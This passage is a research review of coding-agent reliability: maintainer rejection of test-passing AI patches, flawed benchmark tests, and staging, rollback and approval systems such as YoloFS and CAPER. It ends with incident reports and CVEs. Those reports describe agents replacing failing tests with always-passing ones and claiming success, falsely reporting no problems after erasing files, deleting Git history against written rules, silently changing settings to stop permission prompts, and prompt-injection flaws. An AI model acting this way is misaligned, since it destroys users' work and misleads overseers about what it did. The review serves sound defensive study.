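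The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad one. It also rests on only 47 changes, and METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true baseline could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was strict.

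### Style, function and damage to other code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code in the project, and some worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only changes that didn't work or broke other code are false acceptances in the strict sense, so neither gap measures how often wrong code passes.

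The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that METR's report attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on style, where GPT-5 was much weaker.

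A maintainer may reject working code for reasons that aren't always obvious. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote the benchmark's grading criteria, including some that code must meet to be merged. One task is to write a helper function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if somebody later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line of that warning will go to the new place.

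A project can turn some of these requirements into tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with comments from real code reviews, building 303 repair tasks with separate tests for function and for the reviewer's extra requirement. In one task, a program must refuse to save unsupported types of data, and its error message must also name the type. The agents received the extra requirement in writing, yet 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests (34%) did not meet it. The share would probably be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers chose requirements that a natural-looking repair could violate.

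### How far the maintainer study applies

The maintainers had no *continuous integration*, the automatic checks that projects normally run on every proposed change. They knew that the AI-written changes had passed a grader, but had no test or style reports. In a normal project, the checks might have caught some of the style problems they complained about before they reviewed the code. They may also have missed bugs that a test run would have exposed.

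Each model had a single attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer's comments. A rejection in this study therefore means only that the first attempt was not acceptable, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR also asked the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The changes were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of 18 tasks in which METR's own staff reviewed the code.

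No model in the study is newer than late 2025, and later ones write better code. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 main tasks in June 2026. By October, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* listed 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 on a revised version of the benchmark. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, and the scores aren't merge rates, since they combine hard requirements with points for quality. But *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) found that patches from newer models more often behaved differently from the developers' fix, even when they passed all the tests. Some of those patches may be equally good solutions.

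Hiding the source of each change made the comparison fairer but less like everyday review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They also said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes and more on working through critical cases themselves. If practitioners act as they said, maintainers who know that a model wrote the code will accept less of it than the maintainers in METR's study did.

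### When the tests reject correct code

METR's main analysis treats every change that failed the tests as unmergeable, so it depends on the tests rarely rejecting good code. That may not be true for some benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter checked the tasks and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the project's code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task.

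The agent-based review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The faults run in both directions:

| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the task never mentions | Correct code fails |
| The task leaves out requirements that the tests check | Reasonable code fails |
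| The task description points to the wrong behaviour | Code that follows the description fails |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two. A model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI explains that developers wrote such tests to check one particular change, so the tests often require details of that change.

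The engineers named low coverage, the last fault in the table, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. Even the higher figure may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter left out. The filter used records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal an unfair test than a test that lets incomplete code through. For half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS's added tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, although a gap in a test suite isn't necessarily bad enough for the suite to count as broken.

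A broken task doesn't always produce a wrong verdict either. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, these models passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if they passed every sound one. Perhaps the tests were lax, or the models guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder also reports that some models copied the answer from a project's history. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* cites an audit by Datacurve that found about a third of individual verdicts wrong in the trials it reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark.

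### Why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches

METR checked its assumption by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. That looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 30%, and the choice of benchmark explains at most part of the gap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark METR used. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

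The two organisations counted different things. In one of OpenAI's examples, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the task never mentions. That test is faulty whatever patch is submitted, but it wrongly rejects a patch only if the patch is otherwise correct. METR's maintainers also applied a stricter standard, judging whether a patch was fit to merge. Under that standard, if a patch worked but was badly written, its failure on an unfair test would not count as a mistake.

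A stronger model also raises the share of test failures that are unfair, meaning that the tests rejected a correct program. Suppose a set of tests rejects every wrong program and 10% of correct ones. If a weak model writes 100 programs and gets 20 right, the tests reject 80 wrong programs and 2 correct ones, so only about 2% of the failures are unfair. If a strong model gets 90 right, they reject 10 wrong programs and 9 correct ones, so 47% of the failures are unfair. OpenAI selected tasks that a capable model kept failing, and such tasks are more likely than others to have unfair tests. For the same reason, a developer whose good model keeps failing a test should check the test before asking for another attempt.

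METR's sample of 27 issues was also small, and METR says it didn't choose the patches at random. Even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

### Reviewers and stronger tests on the same patches

The maintainers in METR's study rejected a much larger share of passing code than retesting did. SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of passing patches, and PatchDiff led to an estimate that at least 11% were wrong. Much of the difference must come from style, but the studies used different patches, so comparing them can't show which bugs one method finds and the other misses.

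*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applied both methods to 90 Django patches that had passed the ordinary tests, although its reviewers were AI models. Three Claude 5.5 models could read the project and write and run their own tests, but couldn't see the hidden tests or the developers' fix. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

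The researchers started from SWE-ABS's verdicts on 90 patches and rechecked them all using written rules. Of the 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected, 8 were correct, and 7 of those had been rejected because a test required a detail such as a helper's name. This is some evidence of how often SWE-ABS wrongly rejects code, at least for Django. Of the 30 patches that had passed the stronger tests, 3 were wrong on an input that the tests didn't cover. After the recheck, 55 patches were judged wrong and 35 correct.

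At its best setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. That would make it a weak check by itself, but it's debatable whether some of the 25 were wrong. Another model judged whether the issue for each wrong patch required the behaviour that the tests checked. It judged that the issue clearly required it in only 6 cases, and Opus accepted one of those patches. In 32 other cases, it judged that the issue didn't require it, and Opus accepted 17 of those. Across all models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect in their comments.

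Reviewers can also find mistakes that retesting against the developers' fix can't. The AI reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and in 18 of those they pointed to a real defect that was also in the developers' fix. PatchDiff would detect no difference between the two versions, and a test that the developers' fix must pass can't expose a bug in that fix.

Shen and colleagues estimate how much a reviewer would help a gate that already runs the ordinary tests. If one passing patch in six is wrong, as SWE-ABS's verdicts suggest for Django, 83.3% of the accepted code is correct without a reviewer. Adding Opus as the reviewer, at its best setting, would raise that to 91.2% and cost about 12 cents per review.

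## Experiments with staging, rollback and approval before commit

Stronger tests and AI reviewers make accepted code more reliable, but they don't protect the project's files while an agent is working. Several research groups have built systems that stage an agent's changes or undo them. Most of these systems judge commands, such as one that deletes old build files, and don't check whether candidate code passes its tests. Their experiments can still show how well staging and rollback limit damage and how much these methods slow an agent down.

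### Discarding edits with broken syntax

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early system, gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files, alongside the usual Linux ones. The edit command checked each edit with a *linter*, a program that checks code without running it. If an edit was invalid, the editor discarded it, showed the agent the error, and asked it to try again.

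On 300 GitHub issues, the agent solved 18.0% with this editor and 10.3% without any special editor. The gap can't be attributed entirely to discarding bad edits, because the editor also let the agent replace many lines in one step and showed it the updated file afterwards. The figures also don't measure how often edits damaged files.

Like other static checks, the linter would miss a version of `amount_due` that returns the discount instead of the price. An agent that changed the file with an ordinary Linux command would bypass the linter.

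### Restoring files after an error code

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that can undo whole commands. It runs read-only commands such as `ls` straight away and blocks any on a list of destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`. Before running any other command, such as one that installs a package, it copies the workspace. If the command ends with a non-zero exit code, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

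The weakness is that a harmful command can end normally. Suppose an agent runs this:

```
sed -i 's/price/discount/g' payments.py
```

If a command replaces every "price" in the payments file with "discount" and returns exit code 0, the prototype would treat it as a success and delete the copy needed to undo the change.

Yan tested the prototype with 20 attempts in each of four categories. Every time, it correctly ran read-only commands, blocked listed ones, kept valid changes and rolled back failed ones. No category tested harmful commands that end normally, so the results don't show how the prototype handles them.

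An exit code can be better evidence if it comes from running tests. If an agent saved a candidate and ran its tests in a single command, failing tests would produce a non-zero code and the prototype would restore the old file. That would be a write-first loop with rollback, although Yan didn't test the prototype this way.

The prototype's overhead is also higher than the paper claims. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with the prototype. The extra 1.82 seconds is an overhead of 39%, but Yan reports 14.5%. Most of the extra time was spent copying a 250 MB workspace. At the same copying speed, a workspace ten times larger would add about 18 seconds to every command that needs a copy.

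### Staging a whole session

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2026, avoids copying the workspace. It is a file system that sits on top of the existing one, so every file operation by the agent passes through it. New and changed contents go into a separate store, and a map records where the agent should find each file:

| Agent's action | Change to the map | Real project |
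|---|---|---|
| Edits `payments.py` | `payments.py` leads to staged file 1 | Unchanged |
| Renames `invoice.py` to `bill.py` | `bill.py` leads to the original `invoice.py`, and `invoice.py` leads nowhere | Unchanged |
| Deletes `prices.py` | `prices.py` leads nowhere | Unchanged |

The agent sees a project with all its changes in place. Renaming even a very large file copies nothing, because only the map changes.

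YoloFS also records each change to the map in a journal. After every command, it adds a marker that serves as a snapshot. If the agent later edits a file that it had staged before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To roll back, YoloFS rebuilds the map by replaying the journal up to the chosen marker. It keeps the later entries, so the agent can also undo a mistaken rollback.

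Only the user can commit changes in YoloFS. It recognises processes that the agent started and blocks them from committing or altering the access rules. At the end of a session, the user sees a list of changes and either commits or discards them. YoloFS commits one path at a time, so another program could read a mix of old and new files during the commit.

Staging can't undo a read, so restoring files won't make a password secret again once an agent has seen it. YoloFS can therefore pause a command when it tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user whether to allow access.

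Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 11 small projects in which a routine request triggered hidden damage. In one, a formatting tool also deleted documentation. Some tools were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs with no source code. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a list of changed files after every command but no instruction to look for damage.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without it, the agent failed to prevent the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other.

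In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The deletion was only staged, so a user could have rejected it, and the researchers therefore count all 11 tasks as cases where YoloFS protected the real files. But the experiment didn't test whether a user would notice the deletion before committing. *Shall We Approve?* cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A list of deleted files is easier to judge than a command, but many users may approve that too.

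YoloFS rarely interfered with ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Each task was a single operation, such as copying a file, so these results don't show how staging affects a long project.

### Committing one of several attempts

BranchFS, a file system by Wang and Zheng, gives each attempt its own view of the workspace. When an attempt succeeds, BranchFS applies its deletions to the original workspace, copies in its changed files, and then increases a version counter, which invalidates all the other attempts. If an attempt fails, BranchFS deletes its changes and the other attempts continue.

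The commit is meant to be atomic. Wang and Zheng measured commit times of about 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. They did not test what happens if the machine crashes halfway through or another program reads the files during the commit.

They also provide a Python library that can run several attempts at once and commit the first success. If success means passing the tests, this is a staged loop that tries its candidates in parallel. It would give a program write-time safety, but a wrong candidate that passes quickly would be committed instead of a correct one that takes longer.

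### Restoring programs along with files

BranchFS restores only files, so a running program may still have the discarded code in memory, as Dong and colleagues warn. A wrong candidate can then pass its tests. Suppose the first candidate adds a rounding function to `prices.py` and fails. The system restores the old `prices.py` but leaves the Python process running. The second candidate calls the same function and passes its tests, because the function is still in memory. It then crashes in production, where the function doesn't exist.

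Restoring only the process causes the opposite problem, because its memory then refers to files that have changed since.

DeltaBox saves the files and the running process after the agent has finished an action, while it waits for the model's next reply. It freezes the current layer of file changes and starts a new one on top. It also makes a frozen copy of the process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. The new process can continue only when both steps are complete.

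DeltaBox can also save the state before a test run, collect the result, and then restore that state, so temporary files from one test can't affect the next. But it doesn't restore files outside the task's repository, and it can't undo changes on remote services.

Whether Git can restore an agent's work depends on where that work is stored. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a repair task that kept part of the progress in a database outside the Git repository, then stopped the work partway and had new agents finish it. Four of five attempts succeeded when the new agents started from a snapshot of the whole machine, but none of five did when they started with only the changes Git had tracked. Graviet works for Daytona, whose sandboxes the study used, and the task was designed to need the database. Still, a rollback would have the same problem, because undoing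 the agent's work with Git would leave the database changed.

A complete restore doesn't always help. On five ordinary tasks, restarting from scratch succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, while continuing from snapshots succeeded in only 6, partly because a new agent often kept building on a wrong partial solution it had inherited.

### Judging a command by what it did

The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and builds the project again. In a project with a faulty build file, the same command could delete the source code. Somebody who sees only the command can't tell which will happen. *Shall We Approve?* describes CAPER, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it:

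1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container.
2. It runs the command there once, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted network connections, output and any passwords or keys the command read.
4. A second language model reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the command.
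5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Inside the container, this is a write-first design with rollback, but nobody else uses the files before the verdict.

The researchers tested CAPER on two benchmarks. For the first, they expanded YoloFS's hidden-damage projects into 102 dangerous tasks. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. The second, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm such as a leaked password or lost data. The agent used the model GLM-5.3-Flash in every run below.

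| System | Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-damage tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked | SABER tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | – | 19.7% |
| YoloFS, in Claude Code | 35.3% | 22.5% | – | 21.2% |
| Claude Code's automatic approval | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| CAPER, in Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% |

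Claude Code's automatic approval uses a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' effects. Replacing this approval system with CAPER, while keeping the same agent and approving model, reduced harm on the hidden-damage tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Without the report, CAPER's approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When a model predicted the effects by reading the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the report gave the effects observed by running the command, harm was slightly higher than with prediction, at 7.8%, but the approver blocked only one of the 102 safe twins.

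A good report doesn't make up for poor judgement by the model that approves changes. When a weaker model did the approving, adding the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

CAPER also made the agent finish less work on SABER, where it safely completed 48.6% of tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval. With CAPER, the agent more often refused a task or stopped to ask the user. The researchers count a refusal before any harm as a safe outcome, and by that measure the rates were about equal (67.8% with CAPER and 66.6% without approval).

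Other reasons for caution are that CAPER's developers built the hidden-damage benchmark themselves and that each system ran each task only once. The developers also corrected SABER's scoring, although CAPER had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring too. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about CAPER and tried to avoid it, for example with a program that waits until after approval to do its damage.

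### What the YoloFS comparison leaves out

The 35.3% for YoloFS is the share of tasks in which the agent left damage in the staged files for the user to catch. The researchers recreated the commands and change summaries that a YoloFS agent sees, then judged the staged files as the agent left them. They did not simulate the user's final review, so the figure does not measure how often damage would have reached the user's real files.

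The agent went back to an earlier state in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only 3 of those ended with damage. It never went back in the other 36 tasks, and 33 of those ended with damage, bringing the total to 36 damaged results. A user would have had to catch 28 of these, or 78%, to match CAPER's 8 harmful outcomes. That may be achievable when a whole folder is missing, but a user could also review the files after CAPER and catch some of its 8.

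The SABER figures aren't evidence that YoloFS increases harm compared with no approval. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS (95% confidence interval 18.1–24.7%) and 19.7% without approval (16.6–23.1%), but the intervals overlap for most of their length. The agents also ran in different harnesses, YoloFS in Claude Code and the version without approval in SABER's own loop. CAPER's interval, 5.0–9.1%, is well below both.

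It is more plausible that YoloFS made little difference on SABER, since many tasks involve leaks that restoring files can't undo. But the recreated version blocked nothing, so it lacked the prompts YoloFS can show before an agent reads a sensitive file. Those prompts might have prevented some leaks.

### The case for undoing mistakes afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people should often judge an agent's actions after they happen, because code is hard to understand and its result may be easy to check. If the result is bad, the user undoes it. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, their system limits the possible damage by restricting what the agent can access.

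Patil and colleagues' system can use Git to return files to an earlier version. Alternatively, a language model writes a command to reverse the original one, and the system tries both on a copy to see whether the files end up as they began. Git can't track anything outside the folder it manages, so the system confines the agent to that folder. Patil and colleagues don't measure how often any of this prevents harm, and they accept that checking the process first is sometimes better, as with an audit report.

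The CAPER experiments support part of their case. A model shown a command's effects distinguished dangerous tasks from their safe twins far better than one shown only the command and conversation. The agent's 8 corrections in Zhong and colleagues' experiment support the same part of the case.

But undo is useful only if somebody notices the problem. The YoloFS agent could undo its changes at any time, but in about a third of the hidden-damage tasks it never did. Undoing a command also leaves the original job unfinished. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS, compared with 40.2% with CAPER in the same harness. CAPER's explanations of what to avoid may have helped the agent on its next try.

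*Shall We Approve?* concludes that the judgement must come before the commit and from outside the agent. The comparison with YoloFS doesn't test these two conditions separately. YoloFS also keeps changes out of the real project until the user commits them, so its agent can correct mistakes before then. The systems differ in who makes the judgement, whether the agent sees the output first, and whether rollback is automatic. An experiment in which an independent model reviews YoloFS's changes after each command would show how much of the gap comes from the judge alone.

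One of GoEX's options is closer to staging than to undo. For databases, it can hold a transaction open until the user approves the result. The user can judge the result before the change becomes permanent, without relying on a later repair, but Patil and colleagues note that other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish.

### What staging costs

Zhong and colleagues compared three file systems that can stage changes. OverlayFS is the standard Linux tool for layering changes over files without altering the originals. The table compares each system's speed at reading and writing a staged 1 GB file with that of an ordinary Linux file system. The read tests used data already in memory.

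| Operation | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in order | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Writing in order | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Reading at random | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Writing at random | −1% | −12% | −84% |

OverlayFS also failed after about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS's file operations didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated. In a more realistic test, the researchers built the Linux kernel, applied a series of patches and rebuilt it after each one. YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build and then stopped because of a bug.

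Wang and Zheng got better results in their own tests of BranchFS, which read files at 82% of normal speed in its fastest mode. That mode takes a shortcut for files the agent hasn't changed, whereas Zhong and colleagues tested a staged file. Wang and Zheng also argue that these delays matter little when an agent waits up to ten seconds for each reply from the model.

Saving running programs can take much longer, especially when an agent often returns to earlier states. Dong and colleagues replayed searches for code repairs, each of which saved the state about 26 times and restored it about 28 times. E2B and CubeSandbox, which save an entire virtual machine, took roughly a second per save and half a second per restore. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% and 46.3% of their total running time, respectively. DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save, while the agent waited for the model, and 1.86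 milliseconds to restore. Its runs took only 1–2% longer than the model's replies and the commands alone.

In CAPER, the judge model that approves commands takes longer than the rollback system. Taking snapshots and recording effects adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, while the judge typically takes another 3.2 seconds. With about ten approvals per SABER task, the added time totals roughly 40 seconds. The approvals also raise the cost of running the models from 0.6 to 1.9 cents per task.

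A test gate can make one private copy per candidate instead of a snapshot after every command, so it saves state far less often. It also doesn't need a second model if acceptance depends on the tests alone.

### The comparison nobody made

None of these papers compares a write-first loop with a staged loop for code that has to pass tests. The closest designs are Yan's rollback and BranchFS's library, but their experiments measured failed commands and speed.

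Approving commands doesn't fill this gap, because an untested candidate could still enter the live workspace while CAPER worked as designed. Suppose a developer asks for a new `amount_due`, and the agent runs a command that saves the version returning the discount. CAPER's report would show a change to `payments.py`, which is what the developer requested, so the approving model could reasonably allow it. CAPER also leaves changes made with an agent's editing tool to the harness, so an untested candidate could get in that way too.

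A direct experiment would put the same candidates through both loops with the same validator. While the tests ran, another program would load `payments.py` at random times, and the researchers would cut the power during some of the runs. They could count how often the other program loaded code that hadn't passed, how often a crash left such code in the project, and how often files from one attempt changed the verdict on the next. The first two counts should be zero for a correctly built staged loop, so anything higher would reveal a flaw in how the private copy is isolated, such as a link to a real file. The write-first loop's counts would show how much harm the missing protection causes in practice.

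## Public reports of agents damaging files

No experiment compares the two loops directly, so the main evidence of harm in practice is public complaints from people who lost files. Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026.

### What the 290 reports contain

Of these 290 reports, 205 come from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed only 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 were exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated harm, such as an editor that kept asking for permission after the user had chosen to allow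 every edit.

The researchers read 100 reports themselves to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They give no figure for how often the agent agreed with them, so small differences between categories may not mean much.

The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown.

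| Aspect | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Writes 44%, deletions 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project | 42% (system files 15%, users' other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with much effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

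Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% involved some permanent loss. The row on reactions gives another reason not to rely on an agent's own report. In one case, Copilot erased a file's contents and told the user that no problems had occurred.

### A build that ran too early

On Google's AI developer forum, a user called _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes what happened when an agent in Google's code editor Antigravity reorganised some firmware. The agent edited many files at once with a command equivalent to this:

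```python
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Python runs the left-hand `open` first, and its `"w"` mode empties the file before the rest of the line can read it. The command affected about 54 source files, many of which shrank to a single newline, and Git showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. The editor's undo button had no visible effect. The user had to restore the project from Git and lost their uncommitted work.

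The project had built successfully before the edit, but that build could not have detected the emptied files. If a gate had run the build again after the edit, it would almost certainly have failed, and the system would not have accepted the change, but the live files would still have been empty. A staged loop would have kept the originals, including the uncommitted work, because the command would have emptied only the private copy. Restricting the agent's access would have helped little, since its job was to edit those files.

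_Z11 also asks for edits that write to a temporary file and then rename it. This would have avoided the mistake, because opening a temporary file for writing leaves the original there to read. Someone who replied on the forum couldn't reproduce the problem, so the details come from only one user's account.

Rerunning the checks helps only if the agent hasn't changed them. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Cursor's agent replaced a failing test with one that always passes, then claimed success, which is a failure of acceptance safety. Another developer, whose agents kept altering and deleting tests, made the test files read-only, but an agent running under the developer's own account can usually reverse that setting.

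### Work that nobody had committed

In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user says they told the agent not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on one of them, a bibliography, which replaced the file with its last committed version and erased several new entries. Cursor's support staff confirmed this from a screenshot and called it a known issue.

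The loss had to be prevented before `git restore` ran. Tests afterwards would probably have passed, because the command put back an older version of the file that had presumably worked. The sandbox didn't prevent the loss because it let the agent write to the project. An approval prompt could have prevented it if the user had known what the command does.

Staging would have left the new entries in the live file while the agent worked, but a staged loop could still lose them when it copied its work back. A new Git worktree starts from a committed version, so it doesn't contain the developer's uncommitted edits. Copying the whole worktree over the live project would therefore erase the entries. To prevent this, the system has to include uncommitted work in the worktree or refuse to overwrite any live file that differs from the version it started with.

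Cursor's staff suggested turning off automatic commands, committing work or stashing it (saving changes in Git without an ordinary commit) before giving the agent Git tasks, and adding a written rule against destructive commands. They warned that the rule was no guarantee. Committing or stashing work isn't a dependable backup either, unless there is a copy that the agent can't reach. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Code deleted three days of stashed work despite a written rule against the command it used. In another, it deleted a project's whole Git history, including at least 76 commits that the user had not yet sent to another machine.

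Work that seems lost can sometimes be recovered. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during a session. Support replied that the changes should still be in Git's stash, and that the cause appeared to be a bug in the editor rather than its checkpoint feature.

Lost work is less likely to be recoverable after `git reset --hard` or `git clean`. Prejsnar reported in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* that several agents had overwritten work in a shared folder, and that Git commands meant to repair the damage had destroyed more. Support said that Git usually can't bring back work lost this way and suggested looking in the editor's file history. Giving each agent a private copy would have kept them from overwriting one another's files, though somebody would still have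 had to combine their changes.

### A Reject button that deleted files

In early 2026, several Cursor users found that rejecting an agent's edit could delete the entire file. In *Rejecting suggested changes can delete the entire file*, one of them describes how to reproduce the bug by having the agent create a file, accepting it, asking for a change and then rejecting the change. Others lost files that had existed before the agent touched them. Cursor's staff acknowledged the bug and announced a fix in version 2.5, but one user still had the problem in version 2.5.17. In *AI deletes entire source files when rejecting suggested edits*, another user reports noticing the loss when later builds failed because a source file was missing.

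In these cases the user reviewed the edit and rejected it. But the edit was already in the file, so Cursor had to change the file again to remove it, and that second change went wrong. A test gate would have checked the agent's edit, not Cursor's code for undoing it. Tighter limits on the agent wouldn't have helped, because Cursor itself deleted the file.

In a staged loop, a bug could still delete the wrong folder, but rejecting an edit wouldn't normally involve the live file at all.

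### A token that the agent read

In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent in Cursor 2.0 ran a command that displayed a settings file containing an access token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The output, including the token, then went to the language model. Cursor's sandbox allowed the agent to read the whole disk.

The command changed no files, so no test would have failed and a staged loop would have had no changes to discard. Preventing the leak required blocking the read, either with a sandbox that hid the file or with a prompt like the one YoloFS can show. After the leak, the user could only revoke the token to prevent later misuse.

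The restriction also has to cover every program the agent runs. Many editors apply file rules only to their built-in tools for reading and writing, but an agent can also open files through shell commands. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports.

### Security advisories from 2025 and 2026

According to the CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), versions of the Cursor editor before 1.3.9 could create certain settings files without the user's approval, which could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-54135, has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. SecurityWeek reported that Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, told users that suggested edits to one such file reached the disk and took effect before anyone accepted them.

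Tests started after the save would also have come too late, but keeping the file out of the live workspace until it was approved would have closed this particular gap.

The evidence is less direct for GitHub Copilot. The CVE Program's record for CVE-2025-53773, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), describes a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a user's machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.8, in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022. The record doesn't mention edits taking effect before review. Zhong and colleagues make that connection, describing the agent silently changing a settings file so that the editor stopped asking for permission.

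Both records include an August 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation. The records are therefore evidence that the protection could fail, but not that attackers had used the flaws to harm anyone.

Before version 3.0, Cursor's agent could make its sandbox allow writes outside the intended workspace, according to Rapid7's entry on CVE-2026-50548. In a staged loop that relied on this sandbox, a candidate might have written to the live project while its tests were still running, even if the loop's commit step was correct.

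### Why the reports give no rate of harm

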